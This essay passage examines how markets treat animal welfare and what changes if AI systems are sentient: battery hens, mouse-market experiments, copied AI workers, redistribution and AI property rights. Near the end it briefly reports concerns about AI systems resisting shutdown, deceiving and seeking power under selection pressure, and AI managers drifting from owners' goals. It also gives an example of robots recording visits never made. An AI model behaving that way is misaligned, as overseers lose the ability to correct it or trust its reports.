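| The barn's profit | 1.97 million | 25 | 108 | 28% | $19.3 million |

The farmers are right that a miserable hen lays badly. But space is expensive and hens are cheap, so a farm earns more by fitting in more hens, even if each lays fewer eggs. Real barns may be closer to the ideal than this one, but the incentive remains whenever something an animal needs costs money, whether space, feed, bedding or medicine.

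Every trade here benefits both the farmer, who earns more, and the shopper, who gets cheaper eggs. A competitor who gave each hen 150 square inches would struggle to match the price.

Breeding has had a similar effect on chickens raised for meat. *A comparison of fast growing broiler chickens with a slower-growing breed type* reports that they can now reach 2.5 kilograms in 38 days, compared with 63 in the 1960s. A barn can therefore raise up to nine flocks a year instead of five. *Impact of Growth Rate on the Welfare of Broilers* (Riber and Wurtz, 2024) reviewed the research and found that faster-growing birds have more leg, skin and heart disorders and die more often. *Leg Disorders in Broiler Chickens* (Knowles, Kestin and colleagues, 2008) reports that of 51,000 British birds examined at about 40 days old, 27.6 per cent walked poorly and 3.3 per cent could hardly walk.

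### Ten euros or a mouse

Profit does not fully explain this treatment, because the people involved could refuse to take part. In *Morals and Markets*, Falk and Szech (2013) asked whether markets make people less likely to refuse. Their participants watched a video of mice dying in gas, then chose between money and the life of a real mouse. The mice were left over from animal research and would otherwise have died. The researchers bought and cared for the mice that participants saved.

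Some participants decided alone whether to take 10 euros or save the mouse. Others bargained in pairs, a "seller" and a "buyer", over how to split 20 euros, and the mouse died if they agreed. In a third version, nine sellers faced seven buyers.

Of the people who decided alone, 46 per cent took the 10 euros. Among sellers, 72 per cent in the pairs and 76 per cent in the larger market accepted 10 euros or less. The average price of a mouse in the larger market fell to 5.10 euros, according to The Local's *Mice games reveal why we sell out our morals* (2013). When a coupon was at stake instead of a mouse, people behaved much the same in a market as alone.

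Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values. They suggested that this happens because traders share the guilt, follow one another's example, and can tell themselves that someone else will make the trade if they don't. The falling price is weaker evidence than the shares, since nine sellers competing for seven buyers would push down the price of almost anything.

The comparison was flawed because people who decided alone did so once, while those in the markets traded for ten rounds, and the researchers used the lowest price each seller would accept in any round. A seller who gave in once in ten rounds therefore counted as willing. *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir, 2020) separated the effect of markets from the effect of repetition. Participants could take a share of 20 Swiss francs, but if they did, the researchers would not donate 60 francs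 for a leprosy patient's surgery. The table shows how many would take 10 francs or less.

| | One decision | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Individual choice | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Repetition had a large effect, but the market had no statistically significant effect. When the researchers used each person's typical price over the ten rounds instead of the lowest, the shares were 57.1 per cent for individuals and 56.6 per cent in the market. Repetition may matter because people who behave well in one round feel free to behave badly in another. Bartling and colleagues conclude only that neither experiment shows that markets erode morals, and they do not claim that markets never do.

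A much larger test found a small effect. In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) had 45 research teams each design an experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour, and randomly assigned 18,123 people to the experiments. On average, competition made behaviour less moral by 0.085 standard deviations. At that size, a person not facing competition would behave more morally than one facing it about 52 times in 100, compared with 50 if competition had no effect. The true effect varied between designs, with a standard deviation about twice the size of the average effect. If the effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in roughly three designs out of ten.

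One kind of market may do serious damage that the average doesn't show. In earlier experiments such as Falk and Szech's, each person could trade at most one unit, so refusing could prevent some harm. *Morals in multi-unit markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, 2020) compared markets like these with ones where any one trader could supply the whole market. Each trade cancelled a donation of about 1.50 euros for measles vaccines. In the single-unit markets, 16 per cent of traders tried to make trades that earned them almost nothing, compared with 83 per cent in the multi-unit markets. Traders thought the trades about equally inappropriate in both, but in the multi-unit markets the harm would happen whether or not any one of them took part.

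Egg farming resembles the second market, because a farmer who keeps fewer hens leaves room for a rival to keep more. Outside the laboratory, individual restraint does have some effect, since a shopper who gives up eggs slightly reduces demand. But other people offset enough of this effect to make individual restraint a weak protection for animals.

### Paying for a better life

The remedies differ in how they make a hen's welfare worth money to the farmer. Suppose the aim is to give each hen in Lusk and Norwood's barn 100 square inches. The barn would then hold 500,000 hens, and profit would fall from $19.3 million to about $15.1 million if the price of eggs stayed the same.

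| Remedy | What would get the farmer to 100 square inches | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Shoppers choose better eggs | Just under 3 cents more per egg | Shoppers who care |
| Welfare credits | About $9 a year per hen | Anyone who buys the credits |
| Tax on hens | Nearly $15 a year per hen | Farmers, and shoppers through higher prices |
| Legal minimum | A limit of 500,000 hens | Farmers, and shoppers through higher prices |

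Three cents is not much, but few shoppers chose to pay such premiums. More than 60 per cent of Californian voters supported a ban on small "battery" cages in 2008, although most Californians did not buy cage-free eggs. Across the United States, cage-free, organic and other specialty eggs made up only 3.8 per cent of the market in January 2010, according to Bovay and Sumner (2013). In one sample of supermarkets, cage-free eggs cost about a dollar, or 56 per cent, more per dozen.

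Lusk and Norwood suggest how voters could sincerely support a ban on cages without paying extra for cage-free eggs. A shopper who pays the extra dollar bears the whole cost but changes the lives of hardly any hens, so she may prefer to leave it to others. A vote for a ban commits everyone at once. On Oxford University Press's blog, Norwood and Lusk also report that consumers who learn how farms keep hens support ending cages even when they know eggs will cost more. Lusk and Norwood's explanation fits the evidence better than simple hypocrisy, although some people surely do care less when they have to pay.

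Jayson Lusk has proposed a market in animal welfare separate from the market in food. Farmers would earn credits for giving their animals better lives and could sell them to anyone. A vegan could then pay to improve a hen's life without buying an egg, and a charity could spend its money on the farms where it would help most. People would still be tempted to let others pay, unless a government bought credits or required food companies to hold them.

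Credits would also need someone to measure welfare. Animals reveal some preferences when given a choice. Hens prefer outdoor access to a cage, and pigs prefer company to isolation. But a farmer can bribe an inspector to overstate the animals' welfare, and the animals can't report it.

A tax on each hen is easier to check, since officials only have to count the hens. But it rewards farmers for keeping fewer hens rather than for treating them well. It would also cost this barn more than $7 million a year, so some farms might close.

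Legal minimums avoid the free-rider problem and remove the excuse that a rival will use the banned practice anyway, at least among farms under the same law. Before California's ban took effect in 2015, economists expected the state's farms to produce far fewer eggs and shoppers to buy eggs from caged hens elsewhere. California closed that gap by applying its rules to all eggs sold in the state. But a minimum gives farmers no reason to exceed it. *How best to improve farm animal welfare* describes a growing consensus that laws, labels, company policies and more efficient farming are all needed.

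### When the hens gain more than people lose

Whether a ban is worth its cost depends on whose welfare is counted. Lusk and Norwood suppose that California's ban costs people 75 million dollars a year and is worth 100 million to the hens. They also suppose that people care about the hens enough to gain 25 cents from each dollar of benefit to them.

| | Only people count | Hens count too |
|---|---|---|
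| Benefit to people | $25 million | $25 million |
| Benefit to hens | Not counted | $100 million |
| Cost to people | $75 million | $75 million |
| Net result | Loss of $50 million | Gain of $50 million |

If the hens had money, they could pay people 70 million dollars to accept the ban, and both sides would gain. Because the hens have no money, the deal never happens, and the market looks efficient.

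Some economists count animal suffering only if it affects people. John McInerney took this view in 1993, describing animals as resources. The philosopher Peter Singer replies that an economist who left women out of the calculation would be making the same mistake. Lusk and Norwood do not take a side, but think economists should at least work out what follows from counting animals. Animals' own welfare is much harder to count than its effects on people, because nobody knows how to put a reliable dollar figure on a hen's welfare.

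### AI farmers and AI shoppers

An AI manager told to maximise profit would quickly settle on a crowded barn. More than half of Falk and Szech's participants refused to let a mouse die in exchange for 10 euros, and a human farmer who sees her birds every day may likewise keep fewer than would be most profitable. An AI manager would need training or instructions to do the same, and its owner could easily replace it with one that had neither.

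AI shopping agents could help animals if the agents' owners wanted them to. A supermarket shopper can't check how 30 farms treat their hens, but an agent could read all the inspection reports. It could also promise to pay 3 cents more per egg if a million other agents did the same, which would overcome the free-rider problem without a law. An agent told only to find the cheapest eggs would make matters worse, because it would ignore the hens' welfare, which a human shopper may at least consider.

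But animals would still depend on human incomes. If people's spending fell by 90 per cent and their spending on animals fell by the same proportion, the 25 million dollars that Californians would pay for the hens' sake would fall to 2.5 million.

An economy with less human spending might also farm fewer animals, since AI-run firms that produce only for each other would not need eggs or meat. AI could also reduce farming by making substitutes cheaper than chicken. Neither change would protect wild animals living on land that AI-run firms wanted for mines and data centers.

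### Should AI serve human values or all sentient beings?

How an AI manager treats animals will depend partly on what its developers train it to value. *AnimalHarmBench* (Kanepajs et al., 2025) put more than 4,000 questions about animals to leading language models and found that the risk of harm in their answers varied considerably by model and by kind of animal. *Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė et al., 2025) found that models usually recognised when a statement discriminated against animals but rarely condemned it. The models also often wrote justifications for harming farmed animals but refused to do so for other animals.

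The models' double standard resembles the one in the human writing they learned from. Newer models may answer differently, and such answers are only indirect evidence of how an AI system would run a farm.

Moret argues in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* that copying human values is not good enough. He criticizes Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", the proposal that a superintelligent AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had longer to think. This proposal includes only humans' wishes, so animals would count only as much as those better-informed humans cared about them. Moret would include the interests of all sentient beings from the start.

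Moret compares the standard proposal to an AI that extrapolated only the wishes of men, or of the chief executive of the company that built it. After enough reflection, the men might decide to treat women as equals, but few people would want to rely on that. He thinks animals face a worse risk, because people tend to care less about those unlike them, and they already cause animals enormous suffering on farms for the sake of taste.

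Defenders of the human-only approach have two replies. Yudkowsky argues that if animals ought to count, people who had thought about it properly would want the AI to count them. The AI researcher Stuart Russell argues that human preferences already include concern for animals, and that it is hard to justify building an AI that cares more about animals than people do.

In the California example, much depends on the first reply. An AI that counted only people would reject the ban if people gained 25 cents from each dollar of benefit to hens, but accept it if reflection raised that figure above 75 cents, and nobody knows whether reflection would raise it that far. The AI's decision would also depend on whether it inferred human values from purchases or from votes, because in 2008 Californians showed little concern for hens in what they bought but a good deal in how they voted.

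Russell's second, partly political point is that people might refuse to accept an AI that closed their farms for reasons they didn't share, and might then lose trust in it on other matters. Moret himself says that other considerations could outweigh his case in practice. A government could avoid some of the conflict by writing minimum standards for animals into law and requiring AI managers to obey them, but those standards would still depend on how much voters cared about animals.

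## What changes if the AI systems are themselves sentient?

Unlike a hen, a sentient AI system could work, bargain and, if the law allowed, own property. Markets could then reflect what it wanted. But it might also be one of a billion copies competing for the same job.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a society with astonishing technology but no conscious beings, "a Disneyland with no children". *The Age of Em* (Hanson 2016) describes almost the reverse, an economy full of minds like ours that work most of the time and earn little more than it costs to run them.

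### Why output figures miss the difference

Suppose a company runs 1,000 AI systems that design bridges, and sells the designs for 10 million dollars a year. The company's accounts would look the same whether the systems felt nothing, enjoyed the work or suffered through it, because the hardware and electricity would cost the same. National output would also be the same.

Labor's share of income would be no better a guide. Hanson expects wages to become a larger share of world income in his scenario, but the copied minds would earn them, and humans could no longer earn any.

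Asking AI systems whether they are sentient would not settle the question. Hanson points out in io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* that a good enough copy of a human brain could argue just as well as the original that it was conscious. Language models learn from text in which people describe their feelings, so they can produce such descriptions whether or not they have feelings.

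In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 people with relevant expertise whether computer systems that have experiences are possible, and when one might be created. The median participant put the chance that they are possible at 90 per cent, and the chance that one will be created at 20 per cent by 2030 and 50 per cent by 2050. If the first one were a machine-learning system built by 2040, the median answer implied that such systems could together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans within five years of its creation.

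Survey participants disagreed on whether sentient AI systems would have good lives, though they leaned slightly towards yes. Some expected developers to design the systems for well-being, while others expected neglect, mistreatment or suffering during training. The survey probably included too many people who already took the subject seriously, so the dates it gives deserve less weight than the disagreement among participants.

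They expected only a minority of AI systems without experiences to claim to have them. But if 1 per cent of 10 billion such systems did so, 100 million would be making false claims. Some sentient systems might also deny having experiences.

### Why copying pushes wages down to running costs

Hanson calls his copied minds "ems", short for emulations. Each is a computer model of a particular person's brain, with that person's memories and habits. He expected ems to arrive long before other kinds of AI could match people. That now looks wrong, since AI software has advanced very quickly and nobody has emulated a human brain. But his argument about wages assumes only that firms can copy workers.

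He told io9 that competition would push the wage for a job down to the sum of three things:

- the cost of renting and running the hardware
- the cost of training one worker, divided by the number of copies
- whatever extra pay it takes to get two good workers to compete for the job.

Suppose the hardware for an AI lawyer costs 1 dollar an hour, training costs 1 million dollars, and each copy works for 10,000 hours. A single copy would have to earn 101 dollars an hour to cover its costs, but if the training cost were spread over a million copies, each would have to earn only a hundredth of a cent more than 1 dollar an hour. If clients paid 5 dollars an hour, anyone with access to a trained AI lawyer could profit by running another copy, and the new copies would push the fee down.

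Hanson thinks that scans of about 1,000 people would create enough competition to bring almost all wages within roughly a factor of four of hardware costs. The cost of compute limits what human workers can earn in Restrepo's model, and in Hanson's scenario it also limits what AI workers can earn.

The same pressure shortens ems' lives. If hardware costs 1 dollar an hour, an em that works for 8 hours and rests for 16 costs 3 dollars per hour of work, because it needs hardware for all 24 hours. A copy that starts rested, works for 8 hours and then ends costs 1 dollar per hour. Hanson therefore expects short-lived copies to do most of the work.

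A minimum wage would be hard to enforce. If the law set it at 3 dollars an hour, a business that secretly ran a million copies at 1 dollar would save 2 million dollars an hour. Hanson thinks strong global limits on copying could keep wages up, but only with a level of surveillance that would be difficult to manage.

### Would the copies have good lives?

Hanson's scenario could be a great success if judged by human welfare alone. The economist Bryan Caplan, a frequent critic of the idea, calls it very bright for biological humans in a post on Econlib, because they would be immensely rich. In another Econlib post, he says he and Hanson agree that humans could consume far more than they need to survive, while machines that vastly outnumbered them earned only subsistence. But people would need to own assets to share in this wealth, so Hanson advises them not to depend on wages. He expects those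 with nothing to rely on charity, which might consist of an offer to become an em.

If the goal is the welfare of all sentient beings, the result depends mainly on how well the ems live. Hanson thinks most would be glad to exist. In his account, their pay would barely cover their costs, but they would live in comfortable virtual surroundings without hunger, sickness or physical pain. He also argues that productive people tend to be happier.

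That last argument is weak, because a link between happiness and productivity among people today, who have evenings, families and savings, is little evidence about a worker who has none of these. But the ems would not necessarily be miserable. *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (Bostrom 2017), an excerpt from *Superintelligence*, warns against projecting our own feelings onto them. Most people would hate to work constantly and never see their loved ones again, but an em might not.

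Employers would choose which minds to copy. In a review of Hanson's book for Econlib (2016), Caplan expects them to pick the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who serve without complaint. Such workers might be content, or they might suffer without saying so. Competition rewards enjoyment only as far as it raises output.

Hanson and Bostrom also disagree about what a copy loses when it is ended. Hanson expects ems to see it as like forgetting an afternoon, since the original lives on. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) suggests that dying after a few hours could be a serious loss for an adult mind that might have lived for centuries. If so, an economy that ended its workers every evening to save 2 dollars an hour would do enormous harm that prices would not reflect.

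### When AI systems buy for themselves

*When AIs become consumers* (Rushkoff 2025) imagines AI systems that earn cryptocurrency for their work and spend it on energy, memory and processing power. Technology companies could then prosper without human customers. Rushkoff criticizes this future but sees an opportunity in it. If investors lost interest in food and housing, people could run them as shared resources instead of businesses.

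However, most of the spending he describes is on inputs rather than consumption. Memory that an AI system buys to do its job better is an input, like the mining robots in Alexander's closed loop. The system becomes a consumer when it spends leftover money on something it wants for its own sake. For example, it might pay for computing time to prove theorems that nobody else will read. Computer makers would supply it as they supply a human hobbyist. If AI systems did 40% of consumer spending, about 40% of what firms made for consumers would be for them.

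Whether this improves the economy depends on what the AI systems feel and on what their purchases take away from others.

| | AI buyers feel nothing | AI buyers enjoy what they buy |
|---|---|---|
| They use resources nobody else wants | No change for people or for sentient beings as a whole | No change for people, and a gain for sentient beings as a whole |
| They outbid people for energy or land | People lose, and nobody gains | People lose, but sentient beings as a whole may gain |

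The bottom right cell is where an economy could become better by the standard of all sentient beings' welfare while becoming worse for every human in it.

The columns are also hard to tell apart. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) cite experiments in which language models chose as consistently as the buyers in economics textbooks, but also research that casts doubt on whether their preferences are stable. Even perfectly consistent choices would not show that a system had experiences. Someone who thinks that welfare consists of having one's preferences satisfied might say that the theorem-prover benefits even without experiences. But most participants in Caviola and Saad's survey doubted that a computer system could have welfare without them.

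Hadfield and Koh also describe a model by Ely and Szentes in which machines can make either goods for people or more machines. A few "mutant" machines copy themselves faster than the others, and buyers cannot reliably tell them apart. If one machine in a thousand were a mutant, and mutants increased by 10 per cent in each generation relative to the rest, they would make up half of all machines after about 73 generations. In every stable outcome, machines end up producing only machines, and human consumption falls to zero.

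That is as bad as an economy can get for human welfare. It could be good, terrible or neither for sentient welfare overall, because the mutants spread by copying themselves quickly, not because their lives go well.

### Minds that gain more from the same resources

Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that gets far more well-being from resources than a human can. The idea goes back to the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a creature that would gain so much from everyone else's sacrifice that a strict utilitarian would have to sacrifice them all to it.

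"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" describes several ways in which AI minds could become super-beneficiaries. The simplest may be that they need less energy. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten AI minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. A mind that ran 1,000 times faster than a human brain could also experience a thousand years of life in one calendar year.

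Pleasure might also take fewer resources to produce in AI minds. Evolution made human pain more intense than pleasure because a few seconds in a fire can end any chance of having children, while no single meal matters nearly as much. It also made people tire of most pleasures. An engineer could build a mind without those limits.

Some of the routes work only on some theories of welfare. A programmer could make an AI whose only desire is that at least fourteen stars exist. If welfare is the satisfaction of preferences, that AI has an excellent life and needs almost no resources. Many philosophers would deny that satisfying such an odd preference counts as welfare, but Shulman and Bostrom think AI minds could also meet stricter standards, for example by having deep friendships in virtual reality.

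*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* counts copying as another way AI minds could gain more from resources than humans do, since they could soon outnumber humans. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that this confuses the strength of a group's combined claim with how much each member gains. A thousand AI minds might together have a stronger claim than ten humans even if none of them gained more from resources than a human does. The distinction affects policy because a limit on copying would address large numbers of ordinary minds, but not one mind that could benefit from a whole power station's output.

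One response is not to create super-beneficiaries. If morality is about making existing people happy, and not about making new happy people, we have no duty to create them, and may have a duty not to if humans would suffer for it. Shulman and Bostrom reply that a strict version of this view would also give us no reason to protect future generations from climate change. Once the AI minds exist, the argument no longer applies to them.

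### Sharing 1,000 units among humans and copies

Suppose a government has 1,000 units of income to distribute each year. A human needs 20 units to survive and an AI mind needs half a unit. If there are 10 humans and 10 AI minds, an equal split gives everyone 50 units. If each AI mind then makes 99 copies of itself, there are 1,000 AI minds, and an equal split gives everyone about 1 unit, which is enough for the AI minds but too little for the humans to survive.

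Nobody in this example has cheated or treated anyone unequally. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that a universal basic income for humans and AI minds could not last without some privilege for humans or some limit on copying. The table compares several rules, assuming that the 990 copies exist under all of them except the quota.

| Rule | Units per human | Units per AI mind | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
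| Equal shares | 1 | 1 | The humans starve |
| Pay for the cheapest lives first | 50 | 0.5 | Another 1,000 AI minds would leave the humans with nothing |
| Reserve a fifth for humans | 20 | 0.8 | The AI minds run short once there are more than 1,600 of them |
| Copies share their original's income | 50 | 0.5 | Copies are poor because of a choice somebody else made |
| Creators post a bond to support each new mind | 50 | 50 for the ten originals, while copies live on their bonds | A copy is in trouble if its bond runs out |
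| Quota of ten new AI minds | 33 | 33 | Someone has to find hidden copies |

Shulman and Bostrom suggest bonds and quotas for reproduction, and suggest that copies share voting power. The fourth rule extends this sharing to income. They defend such limits by asking whether humans would accept the same limits on themselves. If anyone could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, most societies would restrict the practice, because it would bankrupt any welfare system. A limit that would be fair to humans in that position could also be fair to AI minds.

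Reserving a share of resources for humans is harder to justify if AI systems are sentient, because it favours one kind of being over others that may need or deserve just as much. States already favour their own citizens over poorer foreigners, but people once defended racial privilege in similar terms. Shulman and Bostrom still think a compromise could satisfy almost everybody. If super-beneficiaries received 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans 0.01 per cent, the result would be almost as good by utilitarian standards as giving super-beneficiaries everything, and humans could still be far richer than they are today.

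The compromise relies on enormous growth. In the example, 0.01 per cent of 1,000 units would give each of the ten humans a hundredth of a unit. The economy would have to grow 2,000-fold before that share could keep them all alive.

The arrangement would also have to survive once humans were a small and weak minority. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of AI minds that want to uphold it. They recognise that this resembles designing a child to agree with its parents, although a programmer has to give an AI some preferences, so there may be no neutral choice. An AI built to accept a small share would sincerely approve of it, just as Maria wanted the bottled water after the campaign, so its consent would be poor evidence that the share was fair.

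### Redistribution among minds that can change

Under the second welfare theorem, a government can reach any efficient outcome by redistributing wealth and then letting people trade. In June 2026, Perrier examined what this would require in an economy with AI systems more capable than the institutions that govern them.

The analysis gives each human and AI system a "welfare-status weight" between 0 and 1. An institution sets this weight, whereas the welfare weights in Negishi's theorem depend on income. A penniless person has a Negishi weight of 0 but should have a status weight above 0. A rich AI system that feels nothing might have a positive Negishi weight and a status weight of 0.

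Any being with a status weight above 0 counts in a test of Pareto efficiency, however small the weight. A reform that helped a million people but slightly harmed one AI system with a weight of 0.01 would not be a Pareto improvement. Granting even a little status to billions of AI systems could therefore make it very hard to find a change that harmed nobody.

Perrier identifies seven conditions that the standard proof requires for prices, transfers and rights to verifiably produce the chosen outcome. If the government wants the original 10 humans and 10 AI minds to have 50 units each, for example, its plan could fail in seven ways, one for each condition.

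| What the proof requires | How the plan could fail |
|---|---|
| Some set of prices supports the chosen outcome | Each AI mind needs a whole server or none, so no prices lead to the planned division |
| Who counts stays the same, or follows a consistent rule | A court treats the AI minds as beings with welfare, and the tax office treats them as equipment |
| The law protects rights that money cannot replace | The AI minds receive income, but anyone may delete them |
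| A stable rule says which of an AI's conflicting preferences count | An AI mind asks its employer for more work and its doctor for more rest |
| Nobody manipulates preferences after the transfers | A company persuades the AI minds to want its products before trading starts |
| The law or prices cover copying, merging and self-modification | Each AI mind makes 99 copies after receiving its money |
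| Officials can tell the planned outcome from an imitation | An AI mind secretly passes its income to the company that made it |

The fourth condition addresses what Perrier calls preference superposition, where no single ranking explains an AI system's choices in every setting. People are inconsistent too, but an AI system's owner might be able to choose the setting and so control which preference officials see.

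The first condition is the easiest to relax. In a very large population of minds, the effects of indivisible goods such as servers can average out, so prices may work even if they would fail in a population of 20. No similar result removes the need to decide who counts or to govern copying.

The seven conditions are necessary for the standard proof but do not guarantee success, and Perrier does not rule out other ways to reach the outcome. Real markets never fully met the classical conditions either, and governments still redistribute usefully. The analysis is most valuable for showing that money alone would not be enough. A government would also have to settle rights, identities and moral status before distributing any money, and the theorem does not determine what status an AI system should have.

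### Property and contracts for AI systems

Goldstein and Salib support a form of property and contract rights for AI systems, for reasons unrelated to sentience. *How to Count AIs*, which they wrote with the law professor Yonathan Arbel, argues that the law will need to give AI systems incentives of their own because these systems increasingly make decisions that no human reviews.

Suppose an AI system could gain 50,000 dollars for its project through fraud, with a 10 per cent chance of being caught and fined 800,000 dollars. The expected fine is 80,000 dollars, so a system with a million dollars to lose would stay honest. A system that owned nothing could not pay the fine, so the fine would not deter it. The law could fine its human owner instead, but that works poorly if the owner could not have known about the fraud.

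An "A-corp" would solve the problem by giving the AI systems that run it something to lose. It could own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. It would act through a secure digital certificate, which its human owner would first give to an AI manager. The manager could then grant limited powers to other AI systems. No contract would count as the company's without the certificate, so the authorities could trace every action to a particular A-corp and its owner.

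The certificate also helps with the problem of copying, since courts cannot easily say whether 18 copies of a model are one AI system or 18. AI managers need money and computing power for whatever they want to do, so they have a reason to share control only with systems that have the same goals. A-corps that share control carelessly would lose their resources and disappear. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib expect that each surviving A-corp would eventually behave like one actor with coherent goals, and the law could then deter that actor. Assadi's case for AI property rights complements theirs, since AI systems that own property would have a reason to want everyone's property to be secure.

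Both proposals could speed up people's loss of control. Property lets an AI system save, invest and hire, and owners who consume little accumulate wealth faster. In an A-corp, humans would still legally own everything, but the process that makes A-corps coherent would also align their goals with those of their AI managers rather than their shareholders.

These rights would also help sentient AI workers less than they seem to. A copied lawyer who was free to sign contracts would still compete with a million identical lawyers and earn about 1 dollar an hour. Hanson points out that slavery brings little profit when wages are near subsistence. For the same reason, being free would bring these workers little income. Most AI workers in an A-corp would not hold its main certificate either. To protect their welfare, the law would have to limit copying, guarantee an income or forbid certain treatment,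 whoever owned the company.

### Three positions in late 2026

In October 2026, Anthropic announced a ban, effective November 12, on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models. Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026) reports that the ban covers only extreme cases, so users can still get frustrated or write dark fiction. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. Such a ban does very little harm if they have none, but it doesn't affect how many copies of a model work or when those copies end.

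Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. He calls protecting model welfare "very dangerous" because he thinks models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake*, 2026).

His warning about control does not depend on his view of consciousness, because a sentient system that resisted shutdown could be just as dangerous as one that felt nothing. Participants in Caviola and Saad's survey were divided on how far AI safety conflicts with AI welfare. Monitoring and shutdown might harm sentient systems, but well-aligned systems would need less coercion, and research into what happens inside a model could help with both safety and welfare.

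Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists on October 30 that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, according to Catholic World News's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026). A-corps would partly meet that concern, because a named human would own each one. But they would also let the owner say, sometimes truthfully, that the AI managers had made the decision. A law against cruelty to AI systems would avoid this problem because, like animal cruelty laws, it could place duties on people without making the systems legal persons.

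## Could an economy that values welfare survive competition?

Promoting welfare usually costs somebody money. A farmer who gives hens more space earns less, and so does a company that lets its AI workers rest. Competitors that avoid these costs can grow faster and gradually replace the firms that don't. This is an example of selection pressure, the tendency of competition to shift resources to the firms, owners or states that grow fastest, whatever they value.

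Suppose careful firms own half of an economy's capital and grow by 8 per cent a year, while careless firms own the other half and grow by 10 per cent. The careful firms will have 29 per cent of the capital after 50 years and 14 per cent after 100. If the government instead charges careless firms for the harm they do from the start, and this cuts their growth to 7 per cent, the careful firms' share will rise to 61 per cent after 50 years and 72 per cent after 100.

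Technocapitalism, in which profit funds technology and technology raises profit, would be robustly aligned if its rules reliably worked like that charge. The firms, owners and AI systems that served welfare would then be the ones that grew. People would still have to decide whose welfare the rules should promote.

### Four tests of robustness

Imagine a company whose robots look after 10,000 elderly people at home. The law requires a robot to check on each patient every night, and skipping the checks would save the company $2 million a year. The rule is robust if the company keeps making the checks when circumstances change in the following ways.

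| Test | What happens | How the rule could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Change of owners | An investor who cares only about profit buys the company | The old owners made the checks out of kindness, and the new one stops |
| Copying of AI systems | An engineer produces a version of the software that skips the checks | The new version earns more, so the company installs it in every robot |
| Manipulation of measures | Inspectors start to judge the company by its records | The robots record visits they never made |
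| Rivals under other rules | A company from a country without the rule enters the market | It charges 200 dollars a year less per patient and takes the customers |

An economy that passes only some of these tests may serve people well for decades and then stop doing so. A family firm with kind owners can quickly fail the first test.

### Whom does the machine work for?

The philosopher Nick Land doubts that rules could control capitalism for long. His *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* describes capitalism as a positive feedback loop in which trade and industry keep speeding each other up. In his words, it "grows in order to grow", and mankind is "its temporary host, not its master". Laws that restrain companies act like a thermostat, which turns the heating down when a room gets too warm. Land thinks these laws will fail to keep up with the loop because institutions have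 less and less time to decide anything.

Part of this is true by definition, since Land treats anything that consistently contributes to acceleration as capital. The definition does not show that owners will stop spending money on people, or that governments will always be too slow.

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) borrows Land's idea but reaches the opposite conclusion, writing that "the techno-capital machine works for us". He argues that technology lowers prices, which benefits everyone who buys anything, and raises wages by making workers more productive. He also cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators keep only about 2 per cent of the value their technology creates, while everyone else gets the rest.

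People need an income to share in most of these benefits. Andreessen expects comparative advantage to keep employment high, but comparative advantage does not guarantee wages people can live on. He also opposes a universal basic income because he thinks it would turn people into "zoo animals".

Andreessen cites the record levels that jobs, wages and living standards had reached by 2019, but this history also fits Land's view. An economy that depended on people as workers and customers would have raised their living standards whether or not it would keep doing so once it no longer depended on them.

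Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch" extends the worry beyond capitalism. He imagines rats on an island with so much food that they have time to make art. As their numbers grow and food runs short, a group that gives up art to search for food has more surviving young. Eventually no rats make art, although they were all happier when they did. "Moloch" is his name for the process by which competitors give up whatever doesn't help them compete.

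Alexander thinks four things have held this process back: spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers and voters, and coordination through institutions such as governments. He expects technology to weaken all four. Physical limits, for example, mean that a slave owner must feed his workers to get much work from them, but a robot needs no food. Protecting values in one country would not be enough, because that country would still have to compete with countries that didn't protect theirs. He hopes for a superintelligent AI that shares human values and is powerful enough to end the competition permanently.

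Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that Alexander's essay seems to assume complete selfishness, and that the outlook improves a lot if people are only 95 per cent selfish. Even slightly unselfish people have a reason to support boycotts, inspectors and laws that make bad conduct less profitable.

### The selection argument, premise by premise

The case that competition will eliminate concern for welfare has six premises:

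1. Firms, owners and AI systems differ in how far they serve welfare.
2. They pass these differences on to copies, successors and imitators.
3. Those that gain more resources spread faster.
4. Serving welfare uses resources that could have gone into growth.
5. Nothing repays that cost.
6. Competition lasts long enough for small differences to add up.

If all six are true, those that serve welfare will end up with a tiny share of the economy. Hendrycks (2023) similarly argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competitive pressure will lead companies and armed forces to produce AI systems that deceive people and seek power.

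The first three premises describe evolution by natural selection, and AI systems can already meet them. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes an experiment in which language-model agents earned money by answering arithmetic problems. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers copied the instructions of one of the five most profitable agents, altered them, and gave them to a replacement. One version of the market rewarded accuracy, and another rewarded short answers. Although the agents had no opportunity to plot or strategise, they developed undesirable traits that neither market directly rewarded.

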